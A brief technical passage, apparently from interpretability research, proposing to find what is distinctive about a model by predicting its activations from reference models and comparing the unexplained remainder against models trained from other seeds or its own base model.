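An investigator could look for what is peculiar to a model by predicting its activations from several reference models and examining the part that none of them predicts. Much of this remainder will be harmless variation between seeds, so its size alone is weak evidence that the model is unusual. Comparing it with the remainders of ordinary models trained from other seeds would show which parts are unusual. For a large language model, these extra training runs may be too expensive, leaving its own base model as the closest available reference.
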